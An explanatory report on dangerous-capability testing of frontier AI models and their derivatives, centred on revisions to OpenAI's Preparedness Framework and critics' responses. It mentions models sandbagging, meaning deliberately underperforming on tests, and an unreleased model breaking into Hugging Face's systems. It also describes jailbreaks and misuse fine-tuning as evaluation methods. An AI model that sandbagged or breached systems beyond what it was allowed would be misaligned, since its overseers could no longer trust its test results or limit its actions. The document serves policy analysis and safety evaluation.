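# Safety testing of fine-tuned and derivative versions of frontier AI models after OpenAI's 2025 framework revision

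## How versions of a frontier model are made and tested

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies that develop these models test them for dangerous capabilities, chiefly the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. One training run yields many versions. The developer turns the trained model into a chat product and may then produce a cheaper small model, a series of updates, and copies used only for testing. Customers and outsiders may make their own versions. Each test examines one version, but people also use the result to judge the others. How reliable those judgments are depends on how the versions are made and what the tests measure.

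### From pre-training to a product

A frontier model is a neural network, which contains a huge set of numbers called weights. The weights determine how strongly each simple processing unit affects the next, and training adjusts them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant.

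The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a dataset from the relevant field. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards good ones, judged by human preference or, in mathematics and programming, by whether they are correct. Developers usually alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the model does what they want.

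Developers also train models to refuse unsafe requests after pre-training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and later trained the models to decline unsafe requests. The filtering is meant to limit what the models know. Further training can undo the refusal training, which only changes what the models will say.

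The developer then builds a product around the finished model. Filters may block harmful questions or answers. Scaffolding, meaning the tools, prompts and software around a model that help it finish tasks, might include a web browser, a memory, and code that lets the model plan and retry. Scaffolding does not change the model's weights, but it can greatly change what the system can do.

The developer can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software call the model. Or it can publish them as open weights, which let anyone with the hardware run and retrain the model.

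### Where further versions come from

A derivative version is any model made from an existing one by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or an update. Fine-tuning here is the same technique as before, applied later and usually for a narrower purpose. For example, a developer might further train its general model on a large collection of X-ray images.

Distillation is training a model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of another, the "teacher". The student is usually smaller, and it is a separate network with its own weights rather than a shrunken copy of the teacher. Distillation costs much less than training a model to learn everything from raw data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with only about 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because it requires an existing teacher, distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, but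 it can spread the capabilities of frontier models.

In quantization, the developer rounds a model's weights to a lower precision so that the model costs less to run. Weights stored at 4 bits each need about a quarter of the memory they need at 16 bits. Basic quantization uses no new training data, but it introduces many small rounding errors.

After release, developers keep fine-tuning a model to fix faults that users report and to add recent facts without repeating all of pre-training. Each update may be small, but capabilities can accumulate, so after ten updates the model may be very different from the one that went through the original tests.

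### How a developer tests for a dangerous capability

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023, and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

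The main instrument in most of these policies is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which has five steps.

Testing begins with a threat model, which describes who could do severe harm with the model's help and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes, as one such attacker, a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. The choice of attacker shapes the rest of the testing, because a lone amateur and a state laboratory would need different help from a model and would put different amounts of effort into getting it.

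The second step is to find a proxy test, a safer task that requires the same skills, because testers can't responsibly run the dangerous act itself. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. For hacking, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge, a competition puzzle in which the player breaks into a purpose-built system to find hidden text. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes uplift trials, which measure how far people get with a hard task with an AI system's help.

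*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the hidden assumptions of proxy tests, states that a proxy is reliable only if a system that fails it is also unable to do the dangerous thing. A low score is not reassuring if there is a way to make the weapon without the tested skill. High scores can also mislead. Wallace and colleagues note that a good score on their hacking tests would not prove that a model had reached OpenAI's danger level, whereas a poor one strongly suggests that it lacks skills an autonomous attack would need.

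The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Testers write better prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time or several attempts, and sometimes fine-tune the model. METR warns that without this effort, a test may badly underestimate the model's capability. OpenAI treats the result of any one elicitation attempt as a lower bound, because scaffolding and prompting keep improving after the test.

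The fourth step compares the result with a capability threshold, the level at which the capability would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. No test score corresponds exactly to that level, so the developer picks a score on proxy tests that would indicate the model may have reached it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing such tests, recommends that experts agree on the threshold at the design stage, before results are in. That seems right, if only because a company with a finished product has an obvious motive to raise the threshold. Some developers also add a safety buffer, a margin expressed in computing power or months of progress, so that they are warned before the model reaches the dangerous level.

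In the last step, OpenAI staff put the results into an internal Capabilities Report for a Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as probing by human experts. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, who make the decision. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For the public, the developer issues a system card with the release, which reports on the model's safety tests.

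*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues at length that testing shortly before release misses whatever a model does earlier, during training or while the company's own staff are using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

These tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a model that fails the proxy tasks may be incapable or may not have been tested hard enough. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe, lists what they would have to defend before treating failure as reassuring. They would have to show that the model fails even after fine-tuning on the proxy tasks themselves, that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, and that the model will keep failing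 as it learns or is modified during use. The last condition means that the test result for one version must also hold for all later versions.

### Helpful-only and misuse-tuned versions

Refusals interfere with elicitation. When Wallace and colleagues gave the ordinary gpt-oss a set of long-form questions about biological threats, it scored zero because it declined to answer. The score therefore doesn't measure the model's knowledge, which an attacker could still use by finding a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) or retraining the model.

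Developers therefore test a helpful-only version, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Sometimes this is an earlier stage of the same model, from before the refusal training. But *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. No such earlier stage then exists, so they have to make a helpful-only version separately. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ran an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals of such requests fell to nearly zero, and the model maintained its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

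A misuse-tuned version is a copy that the developer fine-tunes for one dangerous task, to measure the worst case. OpenAI made two kinds from gpt-oss. For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had planted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. They had in mind an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on one.

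Testing a helpful-only version measures what the model can already do once it stops refusing requests, while testing a misuse-tuned version measures what it could do after a capable attacker trained it further. The effect of that extra training varies from case to case and has to be measured. The two versions are easy to confuse because both are made by fine-tuning, but METR lists them as separate elicitation techniques. A developer can also use one without the other. For example, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of what companies report about their tests, has entries that describe helpful-only testing but don't mention fine-tuning for the task.

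### Who fine-tunes, and who gets the result

"Testing fine-tuned versions" sounds like one activity. It can refer to any of these situations:

1. The developer fine-tunes a copy to measure the worst case. OpenAI's staff train a copy of gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, record how well it does, and keep the copy to themselves.
2. Customers fine-tune the model through an API. An insurance company uploads a few thousand of its old letters so that the model will write to policyholders in the house style.
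3. The developer releases a derivative version. It distils its flagship into a small, cheap model and sells that for use in phone apps.

The hacking copy is made for measurement. It is deliberately dangerous, but it harms nobody unless it leaks. The insurer uses a fine-tuning API, a paid service in which the customer picks the training data and the developer trains the model on its own servers, so the customer never holds the weights. The insurer means no harm, but someone else might use the same service to train refusals away. The developer controls everything about the phone model. Even if nobody intends harm, the new version might, as a side effect, be better at something dangerous than the model that was tested, or its refusals might be weaker.

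The situations are related. If customers can fine-tune a model, the developer has more reason to fine-tune a copy for misuse first and see what happens. METR makes the same point about models whose weights might be stolen. But a commitment about one situation does not cover the others. A company could carefully measure the worst case for its flagship model and never test the small model it distils from it. It could also test every model it sells, including small ones, without training any of them for misuse.

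Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can fine-tune it on their own machines for any purpose, with no service or further release involved. The developer has no practical way to monitor them or take the model back. Wallace and colleagues built their misuse-tuned copies of gpt-oss before its release to estimate what outsiders might achieve with the model.

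## What OpenAI's framework required before and after April 2025

OpenAI adopted a beta of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse. Version 2 contains no general promise of that kind, but it has rules for updates, distilled models and fine-tuning by customers. The beta's sections on testing and governance had no equivalent rules.

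### The promise of December 2023

The beta covered four areas: hacking, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI (2023) planned to rate a model twice in each area, on a scale from low to critical. The "pre-mitigation" rating was for the model without protections such as refusals, and the "post-mitigation" rating was for the model with them.

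OpenAI wanted the pre-mitigation rating to reflect the "worst known case" in each area, so it promised to test both base models with carefully written prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". It included the fine-tuned versions because fine-tuning and similar enhancements might bring out more of what a model can do in a given area. A misuse vector is a way of doing harm with the model, so each model would need one tuned copy for hacking, another for weapons, and so on.

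OpenAI was to run the evaluations often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including before, during and after training. A new round was due whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Read plainly, this schedule applied to the tuned copies as well as the base models, so a single long training run could have required several generations of tuned copies in each of the four areas.

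Test results from a tuned copy affected the original model and could delay its release, even if OpenAI never released the copy. The pre-mitigation rating determined how well OpenAI had to protect the weights from theft. If that rating was high in any area, OpenAI could not release the model until protections brought the post-mitigation rating down to medium. If it was critical in any area, OpenAI could not continue developing the model until protections brought the post-mitigation rating down to high.

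The wording left OpenAI considerable discretion. It set no minimum for the computing time, data or expertise that should go into a fine-tuned copy, so a half-hearted attempt would arguably have met the requirement. The framework also had no rule for derivative versions. It allowed deployment only of models with a post-mitigation rating of medium or below, and on a literal reading every small or updated model would need its own rating. But OpenAI did not say whether a distilled model could inherit the rating of the model it was made from, and it may not have considered the question.

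### Elicitation in version 2

In section 3.1 of version 2, OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get from the model it intends to release, instead of starting from the worst known case as it did before. To do this, it tests the model at its highest-capability settings, with the best scaffolding available, and in a version that almost never refuses. It says the effort should fit the access it expects attackers to have, and gives one example, "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

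OpenAI still commits to testing models without refusals, and it may have to fine-tune a separate helpful-only version to do so. It dropped the general promise to also train a copy for the dangerous task. For a model that OpenAI will offer only through an API, Version 2 allows this training but doesn't require it. The commitment is weaker than before even for open weights, because "should be tailored", followed by an example in brackets, is less firm than the beta's "we will be running". OpenAI did train misuse-tuned copies of gpt-oss, in line with that example, before it released the weights later in 2025.

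The change also affects how strongly a model must be protected against theft. Suppose a model stays below High in the refusal-free test but would reach High after fine-tuning on hacking tasks. Under the beta, the fine-tuned copy's score would have counted towards the rating that set the required protection. Under version 2, OpenAI might never learn of that score. The stricter security controls for High models would then not apply, unless OpenAI considered the possible effect of fine-tuning in its overall judgement.

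Version 2 also organises testing around deployments instead of the training run, and it drops the beta's rule about a doubling of effective compute. OpenAI runs a suite of automated tests, called "Scalable Evaluations", on every covered model before deployment. During development, OpenAI will test a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of the model) if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

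### Which models version 2 covers

Section 3.2 has a general rule and four examples. The rule is that the framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it might plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks that go with that threshold. A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which OpenAI sets out how it will reduce the risks of a model and how well its protections work. The examples of covered deployments are:

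- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own over many steps) that substantially extends the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
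- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

On paper, the last two examples improve the coverage of derivative versions, because the beta had nothing so specific. But in 2023, OpenAI meant to test often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change". The fourth example now requires a new test of an update or a distilled model only if the increase in capability is both significant and unexpected.

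This is circular, because finding out whether a distilled model has made an unexpected leap in a dangerous skill requires measuring that skill, and version 2 has no procedure for noticing the leap before the tests begin. General benchmarks, which developers run on new models anyway, would give some warning, but they could miss a leap in a specific skill. A small model might become much better at fixing failed laboratory procedures while its scores in mathematics and programming hardly change.

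### Footnote 6

Footnote 6, attached to the fourth example, covers only models that OpenAI itself distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model it has already found to be below High. Such models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. If an insurance company fine-tunes a model through the API, the relevant text is instead the third example, on enabling fine-tuning.

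OpenAI does not define "safety measures", so it is unclear whether the phrase includes testing. On a narrow reading, it means protections such as filters and monitoring, and the company would still test each distilled model. But version 2 usually calls protections "safeguards", and OpenAI didn't use that word here. Section 3.1 uses "measures" for the steps OpenAI takes to elicit a model's full capability. The footnote also belongs to a section headed "Testing scope", which describes the models the framework covers, not how to protect them.

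The narrow reading also makes the footnote nearly pointless. Version 2 requires safeguards only for models rated High or above, so a distilled model that tested below High would need none even without the footnote. The footnote saves work only if OpenAI can presume that result without running the test. The broad reading therefore seems right, although OpenAI could clarify the footnote.

OpenAI promises the automated tests only for covered models, which limits the effect of how the footnote is read. A distilled model that shows no sign of an unexpected leap in capability does not match the fourth example, so OpenAI may have no duty to test it even on the narrow reading.

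It could still be covered if the parent was only just below High, because a version with some extra training could plausibly reach High, and the general rule would then apply. That is hard to reconcile with the footnote's presumption, though "in general" and "ordinarily" leave room for exceptions. The first example may also apply, since OpenAI can count a small model as a frontier model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release, as it had for models including o3-mini, one of its smaller ones. The presumption is most convincing when the parent is far below High, because a quantized copy is then very unlikely to be dangerous.

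### What the change log records

The first appendix to Version 2 is a change log with twelve numbered items. In item 6, on the new approach to elicitation, OpenAI says it is providing "more detail" and will consider various techniques for testing a version close to "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". A reader without the beta would take this for an addition. OpenAI doesn't mention fine-tuning there or say that it had withdrawn a promise. It doesn't mention the rules on testing scope, footnote 6 or the end of the effective-compute rule in any other item.

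In the log, OpenAI openly lists other things it gave up. It is giving less priority to safety drills, will handle persuasion outside the framework, and has removed the "low" and "medium" levels. The beta had promised capability tests on both misuse-tuned copies without protections and the finished product with protections. In item 9, OpenAI reports that it is moving beyond tests of the finished product, which it calls a "flawed approach". That criticism is understandable, since refusals hide what a model knows. OpenAI neither reported nor defended the change in testing for the misuse-tuned copies.

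In OpenAI's favour, the log opens with "Key changes include", so OpenAI did not present it as complete. Item 6 also contains the word "expected", which is the core of the new standard. But a reader would need to know the old text well to notice the change. The public announcement didn't help either, because OpenAI presented the revision as a set of "targeted improvements" with stronger requirements and did not mention misuse-tuned versions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of leaving the change out of its log, and he is right, judging by the texts alone.

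OpenAI may have recorded its reasons internally. Under the beta, a team that wanted to change the framework had to submit the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it. If OpenAI followed this procedure in 2025, it should have a summary of this kind for version 2, including the section on elicitation.

### Five versions under both texts

The table applies each text to five versions of an imaginary flagship model. Some entries involve a judgement about what OpenAI's wording implies.

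| Version | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship offered only through an app and an API, with no customer fine-tuning | OpenAI tests the base model, misuse-tuned copies for each risk area, and the product with its protections. | OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. It may also test a misuse-tuned copy but does not have to. |
| The same flagship with a fine-tuning API | No separate rule. OpenAI should already have results from the misuse-tuned copies. | The framework applies again if the existing reports no longer reasonably fit. OpenAI decides whether to test a misuse-tuned copy. |
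| Small model distilled from the flagship | No separate rule. On a literal reading, the small model needs its own ratings, and so its own misuse-tuned copies. | If the flagship is below High, OpenAI ordinarily does nothing more unless it has reason to suspect a significant rise in capability. If the flagship is High, the answer depends on its Safeguards Report. |
| Open-weight release of the flagship | The same tests as for the API-only flagship. | The framework applies again if the existing reports no longer reasonably fit. Fine-tuning is OpenAI's own example of suitable elicitation. |
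| Variant with fewer refusals for vetted users | The misuse-tuned copies already show the capability. Limiting access to trusted users can count as a protection. | The refusal-free test already shows much of the capability. OpenAI has to look again at its safeguards if they depended on refusals. |

OpenAI cut its commitments most in the first row. The two texts are most similar on open weights, where OpenAI still names fine-tuning as the appropriate technique. For vetted users, both texts focus mainly on whether OpenAI has chosen the right people. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" as one way to argue that a High model is safe to deploy, and access to fine-tuning is among the conditions it might vary between users. If the parent model is below High, OpenAI could also invoke footnote 6, because it would normally make a variant for vetted users by fine-tuning.

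### Fine-tuning services and High models

The second row shows a gap between two neighbouring sections of version 2. In section 3.2, OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" as a change that can bring an existing model back under the framework, so it recognised that a fine-tuning service can alter the risk. But in section 3.1, it mentions fine-tuning as a test method only for models whose weights it will release. It does not tell testers to fine-tune a copy of a model that customers will fine-tune through its service.

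The principle behind section 3.1 can fill the gap. If an attacker can sign up for the fine-tuning service, the capability they could extract includes whatever the service lets customers train. This is the more natural reading, but section 3.1 does not rule out the reply that OpenAI controls the service and would block anyone who tried to train for misuse, so the expected access is much narrower than with open weights.

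Under the beta, OpenAI would have measured the tuned model before deciding whether to open a fine-tuning service. Under version 2, it may not consider whether to measure it until it is about to open the service, possibly months after the model's release and with customers waiting.

The other gap concerns derivatives of a High model, which footnote 6 does not cover, so the general rule applies. Suppose OpenAI has rated its flagship High for biology and written a Safeguards Report that relies on refusals, filters and account monitoring. It then distils a small model from it and sells that model through the same API, behind the same filters. The small model may well be High for biology too, but OpenAI already has a report on that risk. The general rule therefore does not obviously bring the small model into scope, and the company may not have to test it. In section 4.2, OpenAI expects that it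 can reuse many safeguards in this way and that most deployments may need few new ones.

This makes some sense for capability, since OpenAI errs on the safe side if it treats the small model as being as dangerous as its parent. But the small model is a separate network and may refuse less reliably, so a finding that the flagship resists jailbreaks is weak evidence that the small model does. The third example in section 3.2 applies when a Safeguards Report no longer reasonably fits, but it concerns changes to the deployment of an existing model, and a distilled model is a new one. The Safety Advisory Group could still rule that the small model is in scope.

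The general rule is clear enough in some cases. It covers the small model if that model could plausibly reach a threshold that the parent did not, such as High for hacking when the parent was High only for biology. It should also cover the model if OpenAI removes a protection the old report relied on, for instance by letting it run on customers' phones, where the company's filters cannot monitor it.

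### Changes in 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. It did not replace version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

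The new policy covers smaller disasters than version 2. It defines severe harm to include incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas version 2 covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new policy's section on model reporting also addresses models that change after release. For models under the EU law, OpenAI will carry out a new risk assessment and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The policy's first example is a material change in capability "through further post-training", a term that includes fine-tuning.

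OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. Separately, it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

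The Frontier Governance Framework does not contain the terms "fine-tuning" or "distillation", and OpenAI does not commit in it to testing versions fine-tuned for misuse. The rule on post-training has the same weakness as the fourth example in version 2, because OpenAI must first notice that the model has changed. The six-monthly check at least requires the company to ask whether it has. Light tests at every update would be better still, but OpenAI says only that it may run them.

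In July 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. The beta made this team responsible for designing and running the evaluations, updating the ratings and sending a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. Version 2 does not assign the evaluations to a named team, so disbanding the Preparedness team would not in itself have breached the framework. As recently as May, OpenAI listed a "Head of Preparedness" among those who could propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. Neither policy specifies who would build a misuse-tuned copy if the Safety Advisory Group asked for one.

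OpenAI wrote in section 4.4 of Version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model distilled from Astra would fall outside footnote 6, so whether OpenAI had to test it would depend on the vaguer general rule.

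OpenAI announced a revision of the framework on 18 August, a few weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the change a rewrite, while OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses the milder word "evolve". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* says the reason was that models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a text that dates largely from 2023.

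According to that post, the revised framework will bring together monitoring, security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) across training and deployment. The change is a response to models that do damage while OpenAI is still training or testing them. The post does not mention distilled models or fine-tuning by customers, and it includes no plan to restore the 2023 promise. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices, which may or may not be the revised Preparedness Framework.

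By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes, and it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also thinks it should train frontier models without live internet access. In August, OpenAI had already required its strictest security for work involving Astra or models specialised in hacking, and had paused many research tasks until they could meet the new standard. A copy of Astra fine-tuned for hacking would presumably fall under the same rules, which makes testing a model tuned for misuse slower and more expensive than in 2023. For biology, OpenAI would probably also need a stored or simulated web to repeat the browser training from its gpt-oss tests with a frontier model.

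## Why critics want the strongest possible version tested

Steven Adler questioned OpenAI's tests of misuse-tuned versions before the company withdrew its promise to run them. He worked at OpenAI from 2020 to 2024 and led its dangerous-capability testing, according to Lawfare. In early 2025, he published *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay about misuse-tuned versions, which he called task-specific versions. He argued that companies leave these versions out of their tests, so they don't test the most capable versions they can make and underestimate the risks of their models.

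### Adler's case before the revision

Adler compared the leading companies and found that only OpenAI had promised to test such copies. He called OpenAI's approach "truly laudable" and wanted the others to match it, but he could not tell from OpenAI's public reports whether the company was keeping its promise. He also argued for intermediate improvements at companies that were unwilling or unable to do the full tests.

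A low score from a helpful-only version can be hard to interpret. Suppose the model can answer most questions about a laboratory procedure but fails the test because it loses track halfway through a long procedure. That weakness may be hard to remove, or a few weeks of training on similar procedures might fix it. The developer can't tell which without trying the training, and the two cases call for very different levels of protection.

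Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, went further in a comment on the essay. His team had started work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, and he recalled thinking that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. His colleagues agreed that they would eventually use fine-tuning and would rely on weaker techniques until then. Almost three years later, he was sad that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm.

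Kokotajlo didn't explain why such tests would be worse than none, but he presumably had false reassurance in mind. A company that gets a low score may relax its safeguards, whereas one that has run no tests at least knows that it is ignorant. But "worse than none" is too strong a description of weaker tests in general. A model that scores high without extra training is dangerous, so these tests can give a valid warning. They mislead when a developer takes a low score to mean that the model is safe, especially if the score is just below the threshold.

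Another reader objected that when a developer releases a model, its most capable version does not exist yet, because people later build better scaffolding and fine-tuned copies. Adler largely agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes have internal versions specialised for a field and don't seem to test even those. That gap would probably be the easiest to close, since the companies have already paid for the training.

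The objection does show that nobody can test the strongest possible version. OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds, but Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. He suggests that a developer can get one by adding a safety buffer to its results, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would bring out. He notes that OpenAI does not mention such a buffer in version 2 of the framework.

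A buffer could allow for future scaffolding, which no test can measure. But the developer still has to decide how large the buffer should be, and the obvious way is to fine-tune some copies and measure the gain. With a good buffer, OpenAI would still need some misuse-tuned copies, but fewer of them.

In a later comment, Adler gave another reason for task-specific fine-tuning, saying it would "perhaps" reduce sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Training on the task rewards success, so it could push a sandbagging model to show its full ability. If Adler is right, the developer would need tuned copies to find out what the ordinary model can do, even if no outsider could ever fine-tune it.

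### The *Financial Times* report and OpenAI's record

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published the revised framework, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Staff and outside groups had recently had only days for testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, went through six months of testing.

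The *Financial Times* also looked at OpenAI's promise to test for misuse. Such tests need specially built datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. It was unclear how o1 and o3-mini, two newer models that reason at length before they answer, would do under the same conditions. The Decoder adds that in o3-mini's system card, OpenAI mentioned only that GPT-4o, an earlier model, could solve a specific biological task after fine-tuning, and gave no such result for newer models.

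Stein-Perlman is harsher, writing that OpenAI "ignored" the part of its promise about fine-tuned versions. That seems a little too strong given the GPT-4o result, but one biological task on an older model is far less than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI may have run other tests without publishing them, which would partly address the worry about risk, but the public still couldn't check whether the company had kept its word. Adler's more cautious complaint, that the follow-through was unclear, fits this evidence better.

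The GPT-4o result is also no reason to think that the newer models were safe. If an older model could learn the task, a more capable one probably could too, perhaps with less training, so the result is better evidence that o1 might be dangerous than that it was safe. The implications for o3-mini are less clear, because a small model may lack some of the knowledge that fine-tuning would draw on. OpenAI would have had to fine-tune o3-mini to find out.

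In August 2025, the gpt-oss tests by Wallace and colleagues showed that OpenAI could do this work, but the company had already withdrawn its general promise to do it.

The *Financial Times* raised a separate concern, that OpenAI had tested intermediate versions of models, called checkpoints, and then continued to develop them. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Whether that is a good answer depends on how OpenAI trained the models after testing them. A little more pre-training would probably change the results very little, but a last round of reinforcement learning on long programming tasks could make a model noticeably better at hacking.

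The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint a few months earlier, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). He argued that the data in the system card did not come from the version of o1 that OpenAI released. He also thought that o1's scores on many of the dangerous-capability tests were unreasonably low, and he blamed poor elicitation, meaning that OpenAI had failed to bring out what the tested version could do.

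OpenAI can't easily satisfy the critics on both checkpoints and fine-tuning. Training a copy for misuse takes time, and a few days are hardly enough to build the dataset. OpenAI must either delay the release until it has trained a copy of the finished model, or start from a checkpoint and test a copy of an earlier version than the one customers will get.

Adler seems willing to accept the delay. On 16 April, he published a proposal for a minimum testing period for frontier models, arguing that safety shouldn't put a company behind. Stein-Perlman thinks delaying a release is costly and usually unnecessary. If a company won't delay, he would rather it use a safety buffer than rush to finish every test before release. His approach looks more practical for misuse-tuned copies, because OpenAI could tune a late checkpoint, add a margin for the remaining training, and test the final model more thoroughly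 afterwards.

### How critics read the revision

When OpenAI published version 2, Adler wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, which was probably a lot of work and not strictly required. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, quoted him as writing that people could disagree about whether OpenAI needed to test fine-tuned models, and that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. But he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

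This complaint is narrower than the one in Adler's essay, which argued that companies underestimate risks when they skip these tests. In April, his main point was that OpenAI should have told people it was no longer promising the tests. Someone who considers them a waste of money could agree with that, and anyone can verify it by comparing the two frameworks with the change log. Mowshowitz also warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

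OpenAI was the only company to promise such tests, so it was also the only one that critics could accuse of dropping them. This gives companies an awkward incentive not to make such promises. Adler made some allowance for this when he praised the update. At the end of April, he argued that the industry should not rely on a "race to the top" and needed minimum safety practices.

Press coverage made the distinction between Adler's two complaints easy to miss. Goldman and Kahn's (2025) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, focused on OpenAI's decision to stop testing models for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. They gave Adler one paragraph, which included his praise. They wrote that he had criticised the framework because it "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models".

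That wording leaves out the example of open weights, for which OpenAI still named fine-tuning as a suitable test. The promise OpenAI dropped covered only copies that it would train for misuse and not release. A reader could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had also stopped checking the models its customers fine-tune, or the new products it makes by fine-tuning.

In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, came closer to the issue of derivative versions. She objected to the framework's focus on "frontier" models because OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of the word to avoid publishing safety evaluations of powerful new models. Goldman and Kahn gave GPT-4.1 as an example. Her complaint concerns what a company has to test and publish when it releases another model of its own, not the risk of attackers retraining a model.

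Stein-Perlman, one of the critics, welcomed the section on testing scope because it applies the framework widely. He also considers biological and hacking misuse relatively low-stakes when a model is available only through an API, because he expects small-scale misuse to come first, and the company could then withdraw the model.

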